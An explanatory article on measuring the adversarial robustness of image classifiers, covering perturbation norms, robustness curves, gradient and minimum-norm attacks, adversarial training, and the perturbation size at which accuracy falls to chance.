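# Measuring adversarial robustness by the perturbation size at which a classifier stops predicting better than chance

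## Classifiers, adversarial perturbations and chance accuracy

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might sort photographs by kind of animal, or chest X-rays into "nodule" and "no nodule". Its adversarial robustness is its ability to keep giving right answers when someone slightly alters the inputs to make it fail. One way to measure this is to increase the alterations until the classifier does no better than a guess made without looking at the input, and record how large they had to be. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) built a score on this idea in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*. Most of the definitions needed to understand the score come from work on image classifiers.

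### Scores, softmax and the decision boundary

A neural network that classifies images takes in a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and puts out a list of raw scores, one for each class. The raw scores (logits, in the trade) can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

s_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_V))

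Here z_i is the raw score of class i and V is the number of classes. People usually read s_i as the network's confidence that the input belongs to class i. The classifier predicts the class with the highest confidence, which is always the class with the highest raw score.

Because confidence depends exponentially on the raw scores, modest changes in the scores cause large changes in confidence. Woods and colleagues give an example with 1,000 classes. If one class has a raw score of 10 and the other 999 have scores of 0, the first class gets a confidence of 95.7%. If its score falls to 3.8 and one other class's score rises to 6.2, the first class's confidence drops to 2.9% and the other's rises to 32.1%.

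Every possible image can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each colour value. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each answer, and the decision boundary is the surface where the regions meet and the two top scores tie. If an image is far from the boundary in every direction, small changes will not alter the classifier's answer. With ordinarily trained networks, however, nearly every image lies close to the boundary in some direction, although a random step would almost never reach it.

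### Adversarial perturbations

A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each value of the input x. It is adversarial if the classifier gives a wrong answer for x + δ even though the true class has not changed. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" for the altered images. The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his colleagues then moved the colour values up or down by the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, choosing the direction for each value separately. The change was invisible to the human eye, but GoogLeNet now labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

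An attacker may want the classifier to give one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) or any wrong answer (an untargeted attack). Accuracy does not depend on which wrong answer the classifier gives, so untargeted attacks are the relevant kind for measuring it.

In *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues define an adversarial perturbation relative to a set of allowed perturbations. Researchers typically choose that set so that nothing in it changes the true class. This assumption is easy to accept for changes as faint as the panda's, but harder to accept for larger perturbations, and the measures discussed here can involve much larger ones.

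### Norms and RMSE

To say how large a perturbation is, one needs a norm, a rule that turns the whole list of changes into a single length. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a perturbation with n values:

‖δ‖_p = (|δ_1|^p + |δ_2|^p + … + |δ_n|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. With p = 2 it is the L2 norm, or straight-line distance. As p approaches infinity, the largest change dominates the sum, and the L-infinity norm is the size of that change. The L0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts how many places changed. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a changed pixel counts once, however many of its three colour values differ.

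The choice of norm makes a great deal of difference. Take CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours apiece, which makes 3,072 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Compare a perturbation that changes four pixels by 0.1 in every colour with one that changes every value in the image by 0.00625:

| Measure | Four pixels, by 0.1 | Every value, by 0.00625 |
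|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 4 | 1,024 |
| L1 | 1.2 | 19.2 |
| L2 | 0.346 | 0.346 |
| L-infinity | 0.1 | 0.00625 |
| RMSE | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |

The two perturbations are equally large in the L2 norm, but the second is sixteen times as large as the first in L1 and one sixteenth as large in L-infinity. A perturbation size, written ε, therefore means little unless the norm is given.

The last row of the table is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the L2 length divided by the square root of the number of values. It makes distortions comparable across images of different dimensions. If every value in an image changes by 0.01, the RMSE is 0.01 whatever the image's size, while the L2 length grows with the number of values. Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion this way in 2013, and Woods and colleagues adopted it for their score. An unchanged image has an RMSE of 0, and turning a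 completely black image white gives an RMSE of 1.

A common L2 size for attacks on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Dividing this by the square root of 3,072, about 55.4, gives an RMSE of 0.009. On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common format for ImageNet, the same L2 size gives an RMSE of 0.0013. The other common size for CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. An attacker who changes every value by that full amount reaches an RMSE of 0.031, about three and a half times what the L2 limit of 0.5 permits.

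Authors do not all mean the same thing by "L2", so published figures are not always directly comparable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports L2 distance as root-mean-square distortion, normalised by the number of pixels. Carlini and Wagner also call L2 distance "root-mean-square", but they do not divide by the number of pixels, so changing one greyscale pixel from black to white counts as 1.0 in an image of any size. On CIFAR-10, confusing the L2 length with the root-mean-square error would make a comparison wrong by a factor of 55.

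### Clean, robust and chance accuracy

Clean accuracy, A, is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy at size ε is the share that it still classifies correctly under every perturbation of size ε or less. If even one such perturbation causes an error, the input counts as misclassified at that size. An input that the model misclassifies without any perturbation counts as misclassified at all sizes, so robust accuracy at size 0 equals clean accuracy.

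Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is generally intractable. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. A stronger attack might cause the model to misclassify some of these images, so the count gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Chance accuracy, N, is the accuracy of a naive classifier, which ignores the input. With ten equally common classes, as in CIFAR-10, N is 0.1. When some classes are more common than others, the best strategy that ignores the input is to always name the most common class, so N is that class's share of the data. Woods and colleagues used a set of objects that they cut out of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The set has 80 classes, but "person" accounts for 31.4% of the objects in their validation data, so N is 0.314. Guessing at random among the 80 classes would be right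 only 1.25% of the time. A model with an accuracy of 30% would therefore be twenty-four times as accurate as random guessing, but less accurate than always answering "person". For this reason, they distinguish the naive classifier from the random one and use the naive one as the baseline of their score.

Because the naive classifier ignores its input, no perturbation can change its prediction, and its robust accuracy is N at every perturbation size. Once an attacker has reduced a real model's accuracy to N, the model is no more useful against that attacker than a fixed answer. The model's accuracy can also fall below chance, since a strong enough attacker can make a network misclassify every image.

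### Gradient-based attacks and adversarial training

Training a network means adjusting its internal parameters so as to lower the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class little confidence. The gradient tells the training program which way to move each parameter. A gradient-based attack turns this around: it holds the parameters fixed and uses the gradient to change the input so that the loss rises. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which produced the gibbon. It takes one step:

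x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L)

Each value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss L. Projected gradient descent instead takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves the image back to the nearest allowed point whenever the perturbation is too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) conjectured in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that attacks relying on gradients alone will not do significantly better than projected gradient descent.

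Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why such tiny changes suffice. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 values and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. Moving each value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 0.01 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 3. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.06. Deep networks are not linear, but on this account they behave linearly enough near a given input for the same thing to happen.

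Adversarial training builds the attack into the training. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes, describe the loop. The program draws a batch of training images and runs an attack on the current model to find, for each image, the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels, and starts again with the next batch. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average of the worst-case loss:

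min over θ of the average of [max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

where y is the correct class. The effect is to push the decision boundary away from the training images. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, still count adversarial training among the most effective ways to make a network robust.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a related architecture and found an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the norm. A common explanation, repeated by Wang and colleagues, is that the decision boundary has to bend around a neighbourhood of every training image, and this more complicated boundary classifies new images less accurately.

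*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a deeper reason, using an artificial two-class problem. Each input has one strong feature, which agrees with the correct class 95% of the time, and many weak features, each barely related to the class. A classifier that averages the weak features is right more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by twice the strength of the weak signal turns all the weak features into evidence for the wrong class. The paper proves that in this problem, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy against such an attacker. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

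Real images may not resemble this problem closely. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove that for two-class problems, a sufficiently flexible family of classifiers contains robust ones whose distance to the ideal classifier, measured in the space of inputs, is at most of order ε or √ε. They do not bound the share of inputs classified correctly.

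### Which of two models is more robust?

Making a classifier more robust often lowers its accuracy on clean images, so which of two models is more accurate can depend on the perturbation size. Woods and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one of which was much more accurate on clean images and remained ahead under small perturbations, but beyond a certain size the other was more accurate. Their robustness curves, which plot robust accuracy against perturbation size, therefore cross.

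If the networks were compared at a single perturbation size, the winner would depend on the size chosen. An alternative is to measure the size, S, at which each network's accuracy falls to chance. This takes in the far end of the curve but ignores how accurate the network was at smaller sizes. Bunzel declines to merge clean and robust accuracy into a single figure, arguing that any such figure hides information. But someone choosing between two models needs a way to rank them, so the question remains how to use one number, or one curve, to determine which is more robust.

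## How a robustness curve is built

A robustness curve removes the need to pick one perturbation size in advance. It is built from one number for each test input, the minimal adversarial distance d, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify the input. If the model misclassifies the unaltered input, d is 0.

### From distances to a curve

A model withstands every perturbation of size ε or less on a given input exactly when that input's d is greater than ε. Robust accuracy at size ε is therefore the probability that d exceeds ε for an input drawn at random:

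R(ε) = P(d > ε)

On a test set, the probability is the share of inputs whose d exceeds ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the curve this way. The curve is a survival function, like the share of patients still alive after a given time, with perturbation size in place of time.

The inequality is strict because an attacker with a limit of ε may use a perturbation of exactly that size. At size 0, the formula gives clean accuracy. As the limit increases, the curve can only stay level or fall, because the attacker can still use every smaller perturbation. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) states that "a more powerful adversary can always mimic a weaker one."

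Suppose a test set contains ten images, and their minimal adversarial distances, measured as RMSE, are 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.09. The model gets the first image wrong without any help from an attacker. To find its accuracy at size 0.02, count the images with distances above 0.02. There are five of them, so robust accuracy is 0.5. The two images with distances of exactly 0.02 count as errors. Doing the same at each distance gives the whole curve:

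| Perturbation size ε | Images with d above ε | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

The curve is flat between these sizes, so it looks like a staircase. It drops by 0.1 at the distance of each image, or by 0.2 where two images share a distance. The long step from 0.05 to 0.09 comes from one image that is unusually hard to attack. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so each one lowers the curve by only 0.0001 and the staircase looks smooth.

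### Robust error and the margin curve

Some authors instead plot robust error, the share of inputs misclassified under some perturbation of size ε or less. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, call this plot a "robustness curve". Robust error equals 1 − R(ε), so the curve rises from left to right. For the ten images, it starts at 0.1 and reaches 1 at size 0.09.

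The same paper defines a margin curve, which is easy to confuse with the robust error curve because it also rises. An input counts toward the margin curve as soon as some perturbation changes the model's prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right. A correctly classified image enters both curves at the same perturbation size, because any change of prediction is a mistake. A misclassified image counts as a robust error at every size, but it enters the margin curve only when a perturbation is large enough to reach the decision boundary. The gap between the two curves at size ε is therefore the share of inputs that the model misclassifies and for which no perturbation of that size changes the prediction.

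Göpfert and colleagues drew both curves for the artificial two-class problem of Tsipras and colleagues. The classifier that uses only the strong feature, whose value is always 1 or −1, is 95% accurate. An attacker has to move this feature by 1 to reach the decision boundary, so robust error is 0.05 at every perturbation size below 1 and then jumps to 1. The margin curve is 0 at every size below 1 and then also jumps to 1, so it does not show the 5% of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation.

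A comparison with chance has to count those initial mistakes. A naive classifier never changes its prediction, so its margin curve is 0 at all perturbation sizes, as if it were perfectly robust. Its robustness curve is a level line at chance accuracy, N, so one can see where a real model's curve meets that line.

Attack success rate and robust error can differ because they may be calculated over different sets of images. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) compared 15 attacks on 16 models and calculated the success rate of untargeted attacks only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack. In the ten-image example, an attack of size 0.02 succeeds on four of the nine such images, a success rate of 44%. Robust error also counts the image that was already misclassified, so it is five out of ten, or 50%.

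### Attacking at many sizes

Researchers estimate the curve, like robust accuracy at a single size, by attacking the model. One way is to use a fixed-budget attack, which looks for an error within a size set in advance. Projected gradient descent is an attack of this kind. The procedure is:

1. Choose a list of perturbation sizes, from small to large.
2. Classify the unaltered images. The share that the model gets right is the accuracy at size 0.
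3. Run the attack at the smallest size on the images that the model got right, and mark each image on which it succeeds as lost.
4. Go on to the next size and attack only the images that remain, since a perturbation that worked at a smaller size is still allowed.
5. At each size, divide the number of remaining images by the number in the whole test set.

If the program attacks every image again at each size without carrying forward its earlier successes, estimated accuracy can rise as the perturbation size increases. In an experiment in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (2020), the accuracy of an undefended ResNet (a common type of image network) under the fast gradient sign method was 7.4% at size 0.01, 7.6% at 0.02 and 9.6% at 0.04. This attack takes one step of the full permitted length, so it can jump over errors closer to the image. Every perturbation of size 0.01 is also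 allowed at 0.04, so true accuracy at 0.04 cannot be higher than 7.4%. Carrying the earlier successes forward brings the other two figures down to 7.4% or less.

This repair makes the curve logically possible but does not strengthen the attack. Projected gradient descent reduced the same network's accuracy to 0% at all three sizes. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), an attack is probably flawed if its success rate ever falls as the permitted size grows. Carrying successes forward hides any such fall, so it is worth checking the uncorrected figures first.

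The spacing of the tested sizes also affects the curve's accuracy. Because the true curve never rises, its value between two tested sizes can be anywhere between the values at those sizes, but not outside that range. Suppose someone tests the ten images only at sizes 0, 0.05 and 0.10, gets accuracies of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and joins the points with straight lines. The lines give 0.58 at size 0.02, where the true accuracy is 0.5, and 0.06 at size 0.07, where it is 0.1. A finer grid reduces such errors but needs more attacks.

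The number of attacks can grow quickly. With nine sizes, from 0.01 to 0.09 in steps of 0.01, attacking all ten images at every size takes 90 runs. Skipping images already misclassified at a smaller size reduces this to 30. Using steps of 0.001 instead multiplies both figures by ten.

A binary search on each image needs fewer runs when the grid is fine. Each run attacks the image at the middle of the remaining range of sizes, and the search continues in the lower half if the attack succeeds and in the upper half if it fails. For steps of 0.001 between 0 and 0.09, this takes seven runs per image, or 63 for the nine images that the model classifies correctly, instead of 300. Carlini and colleagues recommend this approach for fixed-budget attacks, as do Dong and colleagues. The search assumes that an attack that can succeed at one size will also succeed at larger ones. If the attack fails by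 accident at a large size, the search moves up and settles on a distance that is too large.

Each run may take a thousand or more steps. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found a way to shorten many of these runs. They studied a version of projected gradient descent in which each step has a fixed length and depends only on the gradient at the current point. If the perturbation returns exactly to an earlier point, the program will repeat the same steps forever without finding an error. Their program therefore keeps a short fingerprint of each perturbation and stops when one recurs.

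They tried this on 12 robust models, with a limit of 1,000 steps per image, and got exactly the same robust accuracy as the ordinary attack on every model. The number of steps fell by about 90% on four of the five ImageNet models and by 42% on the fifth. The largest reduction on any model was 96%. On two models trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, the reduction was less than 2%.

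Stopping when the attack returns to an earlier position saves time on images that withstand it. On the other images, the program can stop at the first misclassification, and Doldo and colleagues found that half of these images needed no more than three steps. The standard versions of the attack in three popular software libraries continue to the step limit even after succeeding. In a sweep over many perturbation sizes, most images withstand the attack at small sizes and most are misclassified at large ones, so the two shortcuts should complement each other. However, Doldo and colleagues tested only one size per dataset, and how often positions recur may depend on the size.

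### Measuring one distance per image

The other way to estimate the curve is to use a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. One run per image produces an estimate of d, and the rest is bookkeeping:

1. Give every image that the model misclassifies unaltered a distance of 0.
2. Run the attack on each of the other images and record the size of the smallest successful perturbation.
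3. Sort the distances.
4. For any size ε, count the distances above ε and divide by the number of images.

The estimated curve drops only at the recorded distances, so no grid of perturbation sizes is needed. The curve can't rise, because an image counted as misclassified at one size is also counted as misclassified at every larger size. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses the same counting method to calculate accuracy over a wide range of sizes.

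Attacks differ in how they search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. One type sets a limit on the perturbation's size, tightens it after each success and relaxes it after each failure, then reports the smallest perturbation that succeeded. The L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner instead minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and a penalty for failing to cause an error, trying several weights to find the best balance. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, used this attack for their L2 curves and raised the number of weights it could try from five to ten because this gave better results. They describe the computation as very intensive for the best models and large datasets.

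A smaller perturbation than the one found may exist, so the estimated distances are upper bounds, and so is the estimated curve. If several attacks have been run on an image, the smallest distance found is the best estimate. With perfect attacks, a sweep and a minimum-norm attack would produce the same curve, except that the sweep would give only the points at the perturbation sizes tested.

Scionis and colleagues compared minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks on 13 models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They ran a group of minimum-norm attacks and kept the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. For the fixed-budget method, they used AutoAttack, the series of four attacks behind RobustBench's rankings. AutoAttack tests one perturbation size at a time, so they ran it at ten sizes per model and joined the results with straight lines. They took nine of these sizes from the spread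 of distances that the minimum-norm attacks had found, so that the points fell where the curve was dropping.

They measured computation in queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one. AutoAttack uses more queries when the model still classifies more images correctly under attack. In their wider set of 30 models, it used 195 queries per image at a single L2 perturbation size on a model whose accuracy fell to 0, and 7,566 on one that kept an accuracy of 77.1%. This is roughly 100 queries per image for each percentage point of remaining accuracy. At that rate, a sweep over ten sizes with an average accuracy of 40% would take about 40,000 queries per image. The minimum-norm group produced a whole curve with between 4,000 and 12,000.

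The study judged each curve by how close it came to the lowest curve that all the minimum-norm attacks in the study could produce together. With 12,000 queries, the group of minimum-norm attacks came at least as close as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models in the L2 norm and on ten in the L-infinity norm. AutoAttack may have been at some disadvantage because its ten points were joined with straight lines. At the single L-infinity size that RobustBench uses for each dataset, AutoAttack found a lower accuracy on eight of the 13 models, although the average difference was only 0.2 percentage points. There is therefore little reason to give up fixed-budget attacks when measuring accuracy at just one size, but minimum-norm attacks usually take less computation to produce a whole curve.

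### Perturbation size and attack effort

A "stronger attack" can mean one that is allowed to change the input more, or one that uses more computing time to look for a change of the same size. Dong and colleagues draw one curve of accuracy against perturbation size, and another of accuracy against the number of iterations or queries at a fixed perturbation size.

The two curves measure different things. Suppose an attack of a given size reduces two models' accuracy to zero, but needs 10 iterations for one model and 100 for the other. Dong and colleagues regard the second model as more resistant to that attack, even though both have a worst-case accuracy of zero. On a robustness curve, the two models are equal at that size. The extra 90 iterations make the attack slower, but d does not depend on how long an attacker takes to find the perturbation.

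The estimated robustness curve still depends on how long the attack runs, because an attack that stops too early misses errors. Carlini and colleagues advise plotting success against the number of iterations and continuing until the plot levels off. As a simple test, they suggest doubling the iterations and checking that success does not increase. For an L-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they report that attacks with full access to the model generally level off within 100 or 1,000 iterations. Attacks that can only query the model may need more than 100,000 queries. They also doubt that it makes sense to model an attacker as having limited computation, since few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

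More queries can only lower an estimated curve, so an estimate from relatively few queries is sometimes enough to reject a model. Scionis and colleagues give an example in which a new model's curve after 4,000 queries was already below an established model's curve after 12,000, so the new model could be rejected without further queries. This inference is safe as long as 12,000 queries were enough for the established model, since more might have lowered its curve too.

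### From spam filters to image classifiers

Curves of this kind came into use in computer security. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in a journal in 2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli tested spam filters against a spammer who could disguise words typical of spam or add words typical of legitimate mail. They measured perturbation size by the number of words changed. Each filter added up a weight for every word in the message, so the attack that would lower the curve the most was easy to calculate. It changed the words with the largest weights first, until it reached the limit on changes.

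The vertical axis showed how much spam a filter caught while wrongly blocking at most 10% of legitimate mail, rather than accuracy. Eight filters performed almost equally well without an attack. As the attack changed more words, their scores fell, reaching zero at between 30 and 50 changed words depending on the filter, when every spam message in the test got through.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call such plots security evaluation curves and apply them to images as well. For example, they plot accuracy against the L2 size of the perturbation for the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that had to recognise 28 kinds of object. They argue that thinking of adversarial examples as minimal perturbations is a misconception, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the decision boundary and will use the whole permitted size to make the model as confident as possible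 in the wrong answer.

This objection does not affect the robustness curve of a known model, though it is a reasonable criticism of minimum-norm attacks as a picture of what attackers do. If a perturbation of size d makes the model misclassify an image, that image counts as an error on the curve at every larger limit, however confident the wrong answer is. Confidence matters more when attackers have to work on a substitute model and hope that the result also fools the real one. Carlini and colleagues recommend that these attackers use images that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence.

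Šircelj and Skočaj called robustness curves "accuracy-perturbation curves" in *Accuracy-perturbation Curves for Evaluation of Adversarial Attack and Defence Methods*, a poster for the International Conference on Pattern Recognition. They objected that earlier evaluations covered only the point where a classifier gets everything wrong, when an error rate of 50% would already be a serious problem in practice. They ran each attack with many different settings and took the lower edge of the resulting scatter of points as the worst case. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) also uses their name for the curves.

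By 2019, Carlini and colleagues had included reporting whole curves in their checklist, but many researchers did not follow this advice. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single perturbation size, five for a handful of sizes, and only five for a wide range. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues were still arguing against ranking models at a single perturbation size, partly because two models' curves can cross.

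Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until accuracy reaches 0%. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) does this too, and treats a defence as more robust than another if its accuracy breaks down at a larger perturbation size. For the ten images, that size would be 0.09, which depends entirely on the image that is hardest to attack. But with ten equally common classes, the model already does no better at 0.05 than a naive classifier.

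## The perturbation size at which accuracy falls to chance

The chance-level perturbation size, S, is the smallest perturbation size at which robust accuracy is no higher than chance accuracy:

S = min { ε ≥ 0 : R(ε) ≤ N }

In the ten-image example, with N = 0.1, the curve reaches 0.1 at an RMSE of 0.05, so S is 0.05.

### A quantile of the distances

R(ε) is the share of inputs with d above ε, so it is at most N exactly when at least a share 1 − N of the inputs have d at or below ε. S is therefore the (1 − N)-quantile of d. With ten equally common classes, S is the 90th percentile of d, the perturbation size at which an attacker can defeat 90% of the inputs, including those the model gets wrong without an attack. For the objects cut out of COCO, N is 0.314, so the attacker needs to defeat only 68.6%.

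Woods and colleagues put S at about 0.03 for one of the two CIFAR-10 networks they compared and at about 0.07 for the other. An attacker has to change the images more than twice as much to bring the second network down to chance.

Robust accuracy never rises with perturbation size, so a binary search over perturbation sizes, using accuracy on the whole test set, will find S without measuring the whole curve.

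S moves further into the upper tail of the distances as the number of classes grows. ImageNet's standard task has 1,000 classes. If they are equally common, N is 0.001 and S is the 99.9th percentile. In a sample of 1,000 test images, that is the second-largest distance, so the result is determined by a couple of unusually resistant images. A larger sample makes S steadier, but S still describes only the most resistant images.

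In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues study how such distances are spread. They use a verifier, a program that can prove that no perturbation up to a given size causes an error. For each correctly classified image, they search for the largest size the verifier can certify, which in theory is nearly equal to d. They tested 12 simple networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For 11 of them, a statistical test supported the hypothesis that the distances follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve.

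If that holds, S can be calculated from the bell curve's mean m and standard deviation σ. For example, an attack that lowers a network's accuracy from 0.98 to 0.1 leaves about 10.2% of the correctly classified images still classified correctly. In a bell curve, that share lies more than 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so S is e^(m + 1.27σ). Most of the adversarially trained networks in the study did not follow a log-normal distribution, so the formula is least reliable for robust models.

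### Chance, zero or a required minimum

Extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero gives a different score, the largest d in the test set. If the hardest of the ten images had a distance of 0.30 instead of 0.09, the point of zero accuracy would move to 0.30, but S would stay at 0.05.

The largest distance also depends on how many images one tests, since adding images can raise it but never lower it. Suppose the distances are log-normal with σ = 0.5. The 90th percentile is then about 1.9 times the median, however many images there are. The largest distance is typically about 3.4 times the median in a sample of 100 and 6.7 times in a sample of 10,000. Testing a model on 100 times as many images could therefore make it appear about twice as robust.

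One can also stop earlier than chance. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* gives the example of a program that reads handwriting for a postal service. If more than 5% of its answers are wrong, the mistakes cost more than the program saves. Such a program is useless at an accuracy of 90%, although it is still far better than chance. Where nobody knows the costs, the paper suggests a default minimum, here written with N = 1/V for V equally common classes:

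minimum accuracy = N + 0.5 · √(N(1 − N))

The square root is the standard deviation of a single guess, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The formula gives a minimum of 75% for two classes, 25% for ten and 1.7% for 1,000. The same paper uses this minimum in an area score called expected viable performance.

Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues, in *Dealing with Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, turn a required minimum into a ratio. They are concerned with accidents such as blur and overexposure. The user chooses a range of plausible alterations, from L to U, and a minimum accuracy Θ. The score is the share of the range in which the model is accurate enough:

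robustness = (total length of the parts of the range where accuracy ≥ Θ) / (U − L)

They tested a network that detects breast cancer in microscope images. Its clean accuracy was 86.46%, and they set Θ at 80%. The network scored 100% for shifts, rotation and zoom, 88% for image compression, 63% for blur, 20% for random noise and 17% for changes in brightness. *ROBY* (2021) describes a tool the group later released for computing the ratio.

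Accidental alterations aren't chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses, so accuracy can recover as the alteration grows, and the acceptable levels may lie in several separate ranges. This makes the ratio easy to misjudge. Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues show in *Efficient Computation of Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* that accuracy can be above Θ at all ten evenly spaced test levels, giving a score of 100%, when the true score is much lower. They therefore test more densely wherever the curve might cross the threshold. For blur on the cancer network, this took 154 minutes, compared with 700 for a uniform grid of 1,024 levels, and the two scores differed by 0.61 percentage points.

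A robustness curve crosses the threshold only once, so for adversarial perturbations the ratio is the perturbation size at the crossing divided by the maximum size. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* points out that the ratio's weakness is its dependence on this maximum. The ten-image model keeps an accuracy of at least 0.5 until the perturbation size reaches 0.03, so its ratio is 30% if the largest plausible size is 0.10 and 60% if it is 0.05. Two ratios are comparable only if they use the same maximum, while S does not require a maximum.

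The ratio also gives every level in the range equal weight. In *Robustness assessment and improvement of a neural network for blood oxygen pressure*, Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues instead weight each level by its probability, because the company that made the sensor knew that small timing errors were more common than large ones. An attacker chooses the perturbation size, so the probabilities are harder to assign.

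*Table2Image* (Lee, Lee et al., 2024) measures the fall in performance from each model's own starting point. Its τ-degradation percentage is the smallest tested severity at which performance is at least τ below its clean value, expressed as a percentage of the largest tested severity. If performance never falls that far, the score is 100. The paper applies this measure to models for tabular data, with corruptions such as irrelevant extra columns and wrong training labels. With extra columns and τ set to 0.03 in AUC (a measure of how well a model's scores separate the classes), a support vector machine scored 10 and one version of Table2Image scored 84.

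Measuring the drop from each model's own starting accuracy favours models that start with low accuracy. If τ is 0.05, a model that falls from 0.95 to 0.90 has failed, while one that stays at 0.60 throughout gets a perfect 100. The cap also gives the same score to a model that would fail just beyond the tested range and one that would never fail.

For the ten images, the stopping points are as follows:

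| Stopping point | Original distances | Largest distance raised to 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 below clean accuracy | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy below 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Chance accuracy (S) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Zero accuracy | 0.09 | 0.30 |

A required minimum accuracy is a better threshold than chance when someone knows what the model is for. But chance accuracy comes from the data, so nobody can adjust it to suit a favoured model.

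### What "no predictive power" means

Woods and colleagues describe S as the size at which a classifier "has no predictive power". Taken literally, this is puzzling, because accuracy under attack usually keeps falling beyond S, often to zero. A two-class model that is always wrong looks highly informative, since reversing its answers would make them all correct.

The attacker, however, can respond to the reversal by leaving some images unaltered, because the reversed model gets wrong every unaltered image that the original model got right. If the original had a clean accuracy of 95%, the reversed model's robust accuracy is at most 5% at every perturbation size. The model's owner therefore can't exploit accuracy below chance by reversing the answers. It is safer to read S as the size from which always giving the same answer would do at least as well as the model in the worst case. The network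 may still classify images well when the perturbations are random.

A constant classifier that always names the most common class has learned nothing. Its accuracy is N before any perturbation, so S is 0, as it should be. By the zero-accuracy criterion, the same classifier would be infinitely robust, since no perturbation can make it misclassify an image of the class it always names.

This result depends on calculating N from the same images as the curve. A random sample of 1,000 images from ten equally common classes might contain 110 images of one class, and a classifier that always names that class would have an accuracy of 0.11 on the sample. If N is fixed at 0.1, the classifier's curve never falls to chance and S is infinite. If N is the most common class's share of the sample, S is 0 again.

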